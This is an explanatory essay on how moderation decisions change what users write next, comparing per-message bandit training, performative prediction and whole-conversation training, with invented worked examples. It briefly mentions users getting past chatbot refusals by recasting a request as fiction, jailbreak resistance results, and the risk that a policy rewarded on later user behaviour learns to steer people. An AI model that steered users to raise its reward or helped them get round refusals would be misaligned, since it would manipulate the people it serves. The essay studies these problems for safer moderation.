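# How moderation changes what users say next, and whether fixed datasets can train for it

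## What a moderation decision sets in motion, and what a dataset records of it

Content moderation means deciding what to do about messages that may break an online service's rules. Social networks, marketplaces and games with text chat all moderate, and so do chatbots, which must decide whether to answer requests such as one for help with a forged prescription. Software makes a large share of these decisions. The European Commission collects a statement of reasons from online platforms when they restrict content in the European Union. It received 3.8 billion statements over six months of 2026, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated, though many concerned product listings and had little to do with conversation.

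A user whose message is removed may drop the subject, spell the insult differently, post the message again or close the app. The moderation model learned from messages people wrote before it was in use, so its training data doesn't record how anyone would respond to its decisions. Some developers think better classifiers will make this gap unimportant, while others see it as a flaw in the whole method of training.

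### Interventions and reactions

A moderation intervention is anything a system does in response to what a user writes. A platform can prompt a user to reconsider an insulting reply before posting it. A chatbot can refuse to answer. Once a message is public, a platform can remove it, with or without telling the user, or leave it up and show it to fewer people. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) classes removals and bans as hard interventions, and warnings, friction and reduced visibility as soft ones.

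What an author does after a moderation decision depends partly on whether they learn of it. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) write in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that platforms typically reduce a post's visibility without notifying its author or viewers. In one of their trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, posts that a toxicity classifier scored at 0.70 or above were hidden from the newsfeeds of members in the test group. The author of such a post could notice, at most, that fewer people replied. European law favours telling the author. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act sets out what a platform must include in its statement of reasons, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

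Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes several interventions used together on its gaming platform. A filter replaces forbidden text with a row of hash marks. Since May 2025, the company has also notified senders that they broke a rule and asked them to reconsider their language next time. In 2026 it added rewriting, which turns "Hurry tf up!" into "Hurry up!". The company notifies everyone in the chat that the message was rephrased and still counts the original as a violation.

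After an intervention, a user may comply (follow the rule from then on), evade (disguise the violation), resist (break the rule again openly) or withdraw (post less, or leave). These responses are hard to tell apart from outside. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) classified what Reddit users did after 11.8 million moderation events. They treated a user as likely to have withdrawn if posting fell more steeply than it does for 95% of users in general, and as likely to be resisting if moderators acted against an unusually large share of the user's later posts. They calculated the probability of compliance as the probability of not withdrawing multiplied by the probability of not resisting. This scheme has no category for evasion, so a user who keeps posting but disguises a slur well enough that moderators miss it counts as compliant.

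The same ambiguity affects Roblox's own results. In the company's experiments, notifications and time-outs together reduced the number of filtered messages by 5%. This could be because players swore less or because they learned to get past the filter. Penalties that began with an abuse report also fell, by 6%. Since those reports depend on other people and not on the filter, this second fall is some evidence that at least part of the change was real.

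Withdrawal can also be misleading, because when a platform closes a community, its members may regroup on another site while the first platform's records show only that they stopped posting. With chatbots, there may be no public activity to count. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, 2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including users who turn to language models for mental health support and mental health professionals. In their accounts, a refusal was a process that began with what the user expected of the system, continued through the wording and any referral, and included what the user did afterwards.

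### How developers train a moderation system

In machine learning, a policy is the rule, often a trained model, that chooses an action in each situation. Here, it chooses an intervention for each message. (Platforms also use the word for their written rules.) *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of the task at Meta. The model receives a piece of content and the written rule, and estimates the probability that the content violates the rule. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system classes the content as a violation. The input can include the account's biography, follower count and recent posts, but it contains nothing about what the author does next.

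People produce the labels slowly, and each label records only whether an item breaks the rule. At Meta, the staff who write the rules first label a few hundred examples. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need correction. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

Public datasets have the same structure. The training set behind *WildGuard* (2024), an open moderation model for chatbots, holds 86,759 items: 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompts paired with a response. It is a static dataset, meaning that it is fixed before the policy being trained goes into use. Developers still rely on such datasets. In October 2026, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu trained a new guard model on *WildGuard*'s data and two similar sets, and measured how well it separated safe from unsafe prompts (*Efficient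 Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). Each item in this kind of dataset ends with the prompt or the reply, so it doesn't record what the user wrote after reading the reply.

Chatbots learn to refuse requests through a related process. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial, harmless answers where earlier models would have refused outright. During training, one scoring model rates each response's safety and another its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two, so a dangerous answer gets nothing however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. A refusal can score well if it explains itself and offers alternatives. Both ratings depend only on the prompt and the final response, so the reward for a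 polite refusal stays the same even if it leads the user to recast the request as a scene in a novel and get the answer one turn later.

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, which means training a policy by reward. The general method accounts for the consequences of actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. Switching the heater on changes the temperature the thermostat reads next, and a good policy has to allow for that. Chatbot training usually drops this feature. Developers draw a prompt from a dataset, the model replies, and the reply receives a reward. The episode then ends, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull does not affect the next. In moderation, a message-level bandit rewards each decision by its immediate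 result and assumes that the decision does not affect which message comes next.

The label "reinforcement learning" on a moderation system is therefore weak evidence that users' reactions affect its training. Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to reward a model for matching the experts' labels and reasoning soundly about the rules, one item at a time. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward covers everything that follows a decision. In the notation of *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), user messages and system actions alternate, each action can depend on the whole history, and the reward for an action may depend on the next user message.

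### What logs add, and what they cannot contain

Besides labelled messages, platforms hold logs of what users wrote, what an earlier policy did and what followed. Conversations produce plenty of this data. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Only 27% were opening requests. About 31% were further attempts at something the user had already asked for, and most of those included comments on what was wrong with the previous answer. These conversations were not specifically moderated, but they show that people respond to what a system does and that their responses can be recorded.

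Each of those responses followed the reply that the chatbot actually gave. Offline training uses a static dataset or logs, with no new interaction with users, so it has the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) explains that the learner does not know the consequences of actions that the earlier policy did not take, and cannot try them to find out. To improve on the old policy, a new one must sometimes act differently, and the log contains no outcomes for those different actions.

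Public records of moderation contain even less. The European database holds billions of decisions, but Cerulli and colleagues point out that it includes neither the moderated content nor anything about behaviour before and after. To fill this gap, they built a dataset that follows 339,125 users through 25 interventions on Reddit. It contains 38.7 million messages from the three months before and after each intervention, including some from Voat, a rival site to which users moved. One community, r/ChapoTrapHouse, appears twice because Reddit restricted access to it in August 2019 and banned it in June 2020. The ban came after ten months of restriction, so comparing the milder measure with the more severe one can't show what an immediate ban would have done.

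### Block or warn: an invented example

An example with invented figures shows how much can depend on the missing reaction. Suppose 1,000 users each try to send one harmful message, and the platform can either block all the messages or warn all the senders.

If it blocks, no harmful message gets through initially. Of the 1,000 users, 500 then send a reworded message that gets through, 200 leave the platform and 300 give up. If it warns, 300 users send the message anyway, and another 100 harmful messages get through later.

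| | Through at once | Through later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, 500 reword successfully | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Block, 200 reword successfully | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Warn | 300 | 100 | 400 |

A message-level bandit compares only the first column, which is 0 for blocking and 300 for warning, so it learns to block. Over two steps, the total is 500 for blocking and 400 for warning, so warning is better because its total is lower. If only 200 of the blocked users manage to reword, blocking is better. The two actions are equal when 400 users, or 40%, manage to reword.

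A static dataset for this case would hold 1,000 messages labelled "harmful". A classifier could label every one correctly, but that would not settle whether to block or warn. Logs from a platform that blocks would help with the top two rows of the table but not the bottom one. Even for the top rows they may be poor evidence, because a reworded message that gets past the filter is logged as harmless.

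Besides the reaction rate, the platform has to decide how much weight to give later messages. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that what happens soon counts for more. With a discount factor *d*, the weighted count of harmful messages is 500*d* if the platform blocks and 300 + 100*d* if it warns. The two are equal at *d* = 0.75, so a platform that counts a later harmful message as less than three quarters of an immediate one should block even when 500 users reword. The table also leaves out the 200 users who left, whose departure some operators would regret and others would welcome.

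In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger calculation of this type, with 10,000 simulated users over 100 steps. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that on average a warning makes a user's later posts 10% less harmful and a removal lowers both harmfulness and activity by 20%. They scored each strategy by how far the platform strayed from target levels of harm, activity and engagement. Removing every post above a fixed threshold scored 0.645, worse than doing nothing (0.462), because it reduced activity. Matching the penalty to the severity of the post scored 0.315. Two controllers that monitored the whole platform and estimated effects 50 steps ahead scored 0.080 and 0.061.

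The gap is large, but not all of it comes from looking ahead, since the controllers also had feedback on the state of the platform and weighed several goals that the simpler rules ignored. The simulation treats effects as permanent and has no separate outcome for users who reword what they say. It shows that planning for users' reactions helps if they react at roughly the assumed rates, but those rates have to come from another source.

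### Three views of the problem

One view is that judging each message separately is enough, because a reworded message is just a new message, which a good classifier can judge when it arrives. A second view is that developers must train a system for the data its own deployment produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem under the name performative prediction. A third view is that systems should be trained on whole conversations, since the good or harm a decision does may only appear several turns later.

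Four questions divide them:

- Do people react to moderation at all? If most users carry on as before, the first column of the table is nearly the whole story, and the other two views ask for costly machinery to little purpose.
- In which direction do they react? Compliance makes a strict policy better than its immediate results suggest, and evasion makes it worse. Where the two cancel out on average, a policy may still need to treat different users differently.
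- Can logs show the reaction? If they can, developers may be able to correct for it offline. If they cannot, someone has to try the new policy on live users, or on a model of them.
- Should anyone train a system on it? A policy that earns reward from what users do next has a reason to change what they do, and a user who has learned the rules and a user who has given up speaking can look much the same to it.

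## The case for judging each message on its own

A moderator can usually decide whether a post breaks the rules without predicting what its author will write next. The simplest way to train a moderation system doesn't require that prediction either.

### The message-level bandit

A message arrives with a context, *x*, which includes its text and anything else the system knows about it. The policy chooses an action *a*, such as leaving the message up, warning the author or removing it. The system receives a reward *r*(*x*, *a*), a number that measures how good that action was for that message. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward, E[*r*(*x*, *a*)], taken over the messages that arrive and the actions the policy takes.

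Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, assume that contexts come from a fixed distribution, whatever the policy does. This is a more general form of the assumption that decisions don't affect later messages. It concerns only what happens after a decision, so the context can still include the user's record and the whole conversation so far. Judging a message on its own therefore doesn't have to mean ignoring its history.

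*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) gives example rewards for moderation: 1 for publishing a harmless post, −0.5 for publishing a hateful one, and 0.5 for blocking any post. If a post has probability *p* of being hateful, publishing it earns 1 − 1.5*p* on average and blocking it earns 0.5, so the system should block when *p* is above one third. An operator who considers hateful posts more damaging can change the reward for publishing one from −0.5 to −2, which lowers the threshold to one sixth.

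Large platforms use this kind of model, which is called a contextual bandit. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta uses one to calibrate the scores that flag posts for human review.

### Scoring a new policy with old decisions

Under this assumption, a platform can estimate how well a new policy would do without trying it on anyone. The log lacks outcomes for actions the old policy didn't take, but the platform can make a simple correction if that policy chose partly at random and its probabilities were recorded. Let μ(*a*|*x*) be the probability that the old policy chose action *a* in context *x*, and π(*a*|*x*) the probability that the new one would. The platform multiplies each logged reward by π(*a*|*x*)/μ(*a*|*x*) and takes the average. This gives more weight to actions the new policy is more likely to choose than the old one was, and less weight to those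 it is less likely to choose.

Suppose a platform has logged 1,000 similar borderline messages. The old policy warned the author with probability 0.8 and removed the message with probability 0.2. Reviewers later marked each decision right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). The new policy would warn with probability 0.1 and remove with probability 0.9.

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Decisions in the log | Marked right |
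|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 800 | 480 |
| Remove | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 200 | 150 |

The weighted rewards add up to 480 × 0.125 + 150 × 4.5 = 735. Dividing by 1,000 gives the new policy an estimated score of 0.735, compared with 0.63 for the old one. The platform could reuse the same log to score many other policies.

As Wang and colleagues explain, the estimate is right on average without a model of how rewards depend on contexts, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one would take. It becomes noisy when the two policies differ a lot. If the old policy had removed only 1% of messages, each removal would have a weight of 90, and one reviewer changing their mind would move the estimate by 0.09. The method also needs the recorded probabilities, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out. It fails on data from a filter that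 removes everything above a fixed score and nothing below it, because such a filter never varies its choice.

The weights correct for how often each policy takes each action, but they don't change the messages in the log. If removals lead people to disguise their insults, a log from a platform that mostly warned will contain too few disguised insults, and the estimate for a removal policy will be too favourable. Weighting whole sequences of decisions can in principle correct for this, but it makes the estimates much less precise.

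### Why chatbot training takes this form

The reward in chatbot training commonly comes from people's preferences. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers one response depends on the difference between the two scores. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% for a response that scores 2 points higher.

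Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe training on such scores as a contextual bandit, or equivalently a one-turn conversation. They object to using it for dialogue because a rater often can't judge a turn without seeing where it leads. For example, when a chatbot lacks the information to answer well, the best reply may be to ask the user a question, but the value of that question depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it.

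### Safe-completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training shows how much a developer can achieve by scoring one response at a time. OpenAI's earlier method taught models to either answer or refuse each request. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of that method with a question about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full specifications when the question was worded like an engineering problem, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

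Safe-completion training assesses the model's answer rather than the user's request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines these choices, using the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. OpenAI also rewrote its rule on illegal activity, which used to depend on whether a request sought advice on wrongdoing and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model still refuses a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information.

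Scoring an answer by what it reveals partly addresses the worry about rewording. A user gains less by disguising the request, because the dangerous details should score badly under any framing. But a user who keeps quiet about a harmful plan can still get the general guidance.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, OpenAI also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safety improved on prompts with unclear intent but stayed about the same on malicious ones, and fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because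 a flat refusal gets the lowest score.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the smaller safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the model that had learned to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers from safe-completion models also tended to be milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

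These are good results for a method that scores each response separately, but the tests have the same limit. Even when a prompt includes earlier turns, the instructions for the automated helpfulness grader tell it to score only the last response. The tests could therefore miss harm from several answers that are acceptable separately but harmful together. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores also lets a less safe answer score higher if it is more helpful. With invented numbers, a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, while an answer with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness of 0.95 earns 0.665. If a persistent user collects several answers of the second type, the total risk is greater than any single score indicates.

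The wording of a refusal may matter for the same reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. Most of the models usually justified a refusal on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. The researchers suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether users change their behaviour, lose trust or rephrase the prompt. They didn't study users' reactions, so this remains a hypothesis, but a score for one response can't measure such an effect.

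### Developments in 2026

OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). For rare, high-risk cases, another model writes short notes about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult. In difficult tests with long conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Both changes add information to *x*, and neither requires a reward for anything that happens after the reply, so they fit within the message-level approach.

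In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Astra was also better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), including over longer exchanges. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but the overview doesn't explain them, so we can't tell from these gains whether rewarding single responses is enough.

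Other researchers have continued to work on single responses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a firm boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. *TRACE* (2026) tests more directly whether single-turn data can protect a model over several turns. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a safe response and a rejected one, with no later turns. TRACE had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared in all 35 combinations of five models and seven multi-turn attacks.

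That result is good evidence that a model trained on single exchanges can learn to resist pressure over several. It also supports an argument against training on whole dialogues, which mainly covers the strategies those dialogues happen to contain. But the tests measure whether an attacker obtains harmful content, not whether an ordinary user accepts a refusal, misunderstands it or gives up on the service.

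### Why stop at one message?

The most basic argument is that whether a message breaks a rule often doesn't depend on what follows. A post that reveals someone's home address is a violation whether the author apologises or posts it again, and the person who lives there needs it taken down either way. Judging each message on its own also keeps the response in proportion to the offence. Tessa and colleagues, who favour planning ahead, acknowledge that severe responses to minor violations may be undesirable even when they improve the platform as a whole.

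Many users also face only one intervention, so there is no later one for it to affect. This limits the benefit of planning a sequence of warnings and penalties, although a single removal can still make someone leave.

Judging each message on its own also has practical advantages. A label that records whether a message breaks a rule remains valid if the platform replaces warnings with removals, while a record of how users reacted to warnings may not. Training is more stable because the model's mistakes don't change the data, and developers can retrain periodically as language changes. Anyone who has the message, its context and the rule can check a decision.

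In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut old conversations off after a user's message, had a new OpenAI model write the next response and counted how often it misbehaved. Their estimates differed from the rates after release by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private ChatGPT data and 2.44 with WildChat, which anyone can download. The WildChat estimates are too imprecise for fine comparisons, but they give outsiders a rough check without access to a company's logs or users.

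A reward that ends with the decision also gives the system no reason to steer people, because nothing they do later can increase it.

### When one step gives the right answer

People may react to moderation and the message-level bandit may still choose correctly. To see when, let *L*(*x*, *a*) be the total reward from everything that follows action *a*, given how the system will act later. The best action has the highest *r* + *L*, while the bandit picks the one with the highest *r*. If *a* has a better immediate result than *b*, the bandit is right to choose *a* over *b* exactly when

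*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) ≥ *L*(*x*, *b*) − *L*(*x*, *a*).

In other words, the immediate advantage of *a* must be at least as large as any later disadvantage. This always holds if users don't react. It also holds if they react strongly but in the same way to every available action, or if their reaction favours the action that already looked better.

In the earlier example, blocking at first leads to 300 fewer harmful messages than warning. Later it leads to 400 more if 500 users reword successfully, but only 100 more if 200 do. In the second case the bandit ranks blocking above warning correctly, even though it predicts that blocking will lead to no harmful messages and it actually leads to 200.

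Mistakes should therefore be most common where the immediate results are close. A platform gains so much by removing a credible death threat that the author's reaction is unlikely to change the decision. With a mild insult, a warning and a removal may have almost equally good immediate results, so even a weak reaction can determine which is better. If the later rewards of the available actions never differ by more than some amount, a message-level policy loses at most that amount per decision, but these losses can add up when it moderates the same person repeatedly.

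The inequality covers the effects of one decision on what follows it. Users can also learn about a filter from one another, which changes the mix of messages even among people the filter has never moderated. Williams and colleagues measured how much the mix changed between two versions of ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from when it was in use and from when GPT-5.2 was in use, then compared how often it misbehaved in each set. Across 20 types of misbehaviour, the two rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Flaws in the simulation caused much larger errors. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

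OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error factor of only 1.2 for a later version of the method. But this figure compares a simulation of GPT-5.5 with real use of the same model, so it measures the quality of the simulation, not how users respond to a new model.

The ChatGPT results favour the message-level view, but they come from successive models by one company and count the models' errors rather than how users responded to refusals. A platform that switches from silently hiding posts to warning their authors may change users' experience far more than a move between those models did. A factor of 2.5 can also matter, since in the blocking example it is the difference between 200 and 500 successful rewordings.

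## The case for training on the data a policy creates

Even a platform that judges each message separately retrains its model as language changes. After the first update, the new training data comes from users whose messages the old model has already moderated. Some have dropped the insults it caught, and others have found spellings it misses. The old model has therefore shaped the data that developers use to evaluate it and to train its successor. On the second view, developers should account for this effect when they choose a model, instead of only responding to it afterwards.

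### Predictions that change their target

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so become wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one forecast will still exactly match the outcome it produces if the outcome stays within fixed limits and small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

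*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), *z* for one item of data and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss, which measures how badly the model handles that item. In standard theory, the items come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that appears once model θ is in use, and call D a distribution map. For moderation, a complete map would give the mix of messages people would send under each possible policy.

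A model's performative risk is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where *z* comes from D(θ).

The symbol θ appears twice because changing the model changes both how it treats each message and which messages arrive. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is one that no other model can beat on the data the stable model produces. If developers retrain it on that data, they get the same model back.

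A model can be stable without being optimal, or the reverse. Stability is easier to check, since a developer can retrain on current data and see whether the model changes. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the available data never contradicts them even when a better model exists.

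### When retraining settles

Suppose developers put a model into use, collect the resulting data, train the next model to minimise the loss on it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The symbols have these meanings:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the data reacts to the model. If two models are a distance *r* apart, their data distributions are at most ε*r* apart. The distance between distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting how much moves and how far.
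- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss rises as θ changes. A larger γ means a more sharply curved loss with a clearer lowest point.

The proof compares two models a distance *r* apart. The data they create differs by at most ε*r*, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε*r*. The slope rises at a rate of at least γ, so the lowest points of the two losses, which are the retrained models, are at most (εβ/γ)*r* apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer, and every starting point leads to the same stable model.

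If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data flips at a threshold. In moderation, this could mean that abusers post freely while a filter's strictness is below one half and disappear at one half. A model trained on heavy abuse becomes as strict as possible, and the abuse stops. The next model, trained on clean data, blocks nothing, and the abuse returns. The cycle continues indefinitely, although a constant strictness of one half would have kept the abusers away with a lower loss.

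The theorem doesn't apply directly to most modern moderation systems because they are neural networks, whose loss is not generally convex in their parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later results that require convexity only in the model's outputs, which is easier to satisfy, or that guarantee only an approximately stable model. The theorem's conditions can also be stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed their financial details to suit a bank's model. When they retrained the model in small steps, it settled when sensitivity was low, even though none of the sensitivities they tried met the theoretical condition for that method.

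### A filter that deters or provokes

An invented example shows why settling down is not enough. Let θ be the strictness of a filter, from 0 to 1, and let *z* be the amount of harmful traffic. The loss is

*z*(1 − θ) + θ²/2.

The first term is the harmful traffic that gets through. The second is the burden of strictness on everyone else, which grows faster as strictness increases. For a fixed *z*, the loss is lowest at θ = *z*, so a developer who retrains sets the strictness equal to the latest amount of harmful traffic.

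With no moderation, *z* is 0.4. If strictness deters people, so that *z* = 0.4 − 0.2θ, successive rounds of retraining from a strictness of 0 give 0.40, 0.32, 0.336 and then about 0.333. If strictness instead provokes people, so that *z* = 0.4 + 0.2θ, retraining from 0 gives 0.40, 0.48, 0.496 and eventually 0.50. In both cases ε is 0.2 and β and γ are both 1, so the distance to the final value shrinks to a fifth of its previous size in every round.

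| | Strictness | Harmful traffic | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, after retraining | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.278 |
| Deterrence, optimum | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.271 |
| Provocation, after retraining | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Provocation, optimum | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.367 |

Retraining converges whether strictness deters people or provokes them, but it converges to the wrong policy because each update takes the current traffic as given. The policy ends up too lenient if strictness deters people, since retraining leaves out that benefit, and too strict if strictness provokes them, since it leaves out that harm. The convergence condition can't be used to detect either error, because ε measures the size of the reaction and not its direction. A team whose strictness provokes users would see harmful traffic grow with each update and might conclude that its users were getting worse.

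The optimal policy can look like a mistake at first. In the deterrence case, raising the strictness from 0.33 to 0.43 increases the loss on current traffic from 0.278 to 0.282. The change is worthwhile only because harmful traffic then falls, which brings the loss down to 0.271. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, or doing better on the data as it is, and steering, or shifting the data to be more favourable. They call a platform's ability to steer people its performative power.

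With these figures, the stable model's loss is only about 2% above the lowest possible. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Here that limit is 0.4, and the actual distances are 0.10 and 0.17. But if deterrence is four times as strong (*z* = 0.4 − 0.8θ), retraining still converges, but to a model with a loss of 0.198, compared with 0.123 for the best policy.

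Retraining may not improve on a static dataset. A developer who trained once, on traffic from before any moderation, would choose a strictness of 0.4. The loss would be 0.272 under deterrence and 0.368 under provocation, both lower than the retrained model's. But if unmoderated traffic started at 0.9 and deterrence worked in the same way, retraining would have the lower loss, 0.469 against 0.477. A developer who knows only that a model was retrained on fresh data therefore can't tell whether it is better than the one it replaced.

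Accurate predictions after deployment don't prove that a model is good, either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they cause and still give the highest performative risk of any model. Suppose a platform restricts users whom it considers 80% likely to offend again, and the restriction angers them so much that 80% do. If only 10% would have offended again without the restriction, a forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate and far less harmful.

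### Reactions that build up over time

The distribution map depends only on the current model, not on what came before it. In practice, people need time to notice a new rule, and what they do next depends partly on what they were doing before. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the previous data distribution and the current model and returns the next distribution.

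In one of their examples, different groups respond at different speeds. Frequent posters might react to this week's filter while occasional visitors still write for last month's. In another example, a fixed share δ of the population adapts in each round and the rest carries on as before:

new data = (1 − δ) × old data + δ × D(θ).

When users react slowly, a better policy can look worse at first. Suppose δ is one quarter and each round lasts a week. The platform in the deterrence example raises its strictness from 0.33 to 0.43, the optimum. After one week the loss is 0.280, compared with 0.278 under the old policy, so a platform that relied on a one-week trial would reject the change. After two weeks the two policies have the same loss, and after three the stricter policy has the lower loss, at 0.276.

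Memory also makes retraining less reliable. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now also limits how far differences in the old data carry over into the new. When β and γ are equal, as in the strictness example, this condition requires ε to be below 0.5 instead of below 1. They give an example in which values of ε between 0.5 and 1 make each update larger than the last.

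Developers can also wait for reactions to settle before they retrain. Brown and colleagues tested this in a loan simulation with three groups that responded at different speeds. When reactions were weak or moderate, waiting required fewer rounds of retraining than updating without waiting, but it always took longer overall. For a moderation team with few expert labels, fewer rounds could be worth the delay.

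These results assume that the population follows a fixed transition rule, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of models. Its goal is a stable sequence of models, meaning that no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that arose. This setting describes a platform more realistically, but stability has the same weakness as in the simpler setting, because it compares models on the data the platform received, not on the data a different policy would have produced.

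### Trying whole policies

To find the best policy, a developer needs to know how people would respond to policies that aren't in use yet. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats each complete model as one arm of a slot machine. The developer puts a model into use (for a week, in the paper's example), observes the data it produces and then chooses the next model. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total, over all the models tried, of each one's performative risk minus the lowest possible risk. A retrained model that is stable but not optimal adds to regret every week it stays in use.

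This is a deployment-level bandit, and it can account for feedback that a message-level bandit misses. In the earlier choice between blocking and warning, the message-level bandit selects blocking, but a deployment-level bandit selects warning if it runs each policy long enough to include the rewording. It doesn't need a theory of why people reword, but their reactions must settle before anyone reads the result. Each trial must also show how people would behave if the policy applied to everyone. If users under one policy pass on new spellings to users under another, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of each policy.

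Each trial exposes people to a policy that may be worse, so developers want as few trials as possible. Jagadeesan and colleagues reduce the number needed by using the data from each trial as well as its overall score. Once a model has been in use for a week, developers have a sample of the messages people sent and can calculate how any other model would have handled them. The other model's true risk differs from the risk calculated this way only because people would react differently to it, and the difference is at most *L*ε times the distance between the models.

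In the deterrence example, suppose the platform runs at a strictness of 0.33 and knows that ε is at most 0.2. On the current traffic, a strictness of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.438. People's reactions could lower that loss by at most 0.113, to 0.325. That is still worse than the current loss of 0.278, so the platform can rule out a strictness of 0.9 without trying it. It can't rule out a strictness of 0.43, because the loss there could be anywhere from 0.263 to 0.301.

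Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that after *T* deployments the total regret grows no faster than

√*T* + *T*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2)) × (*L*ε)^(*d*/(*d*+2)),

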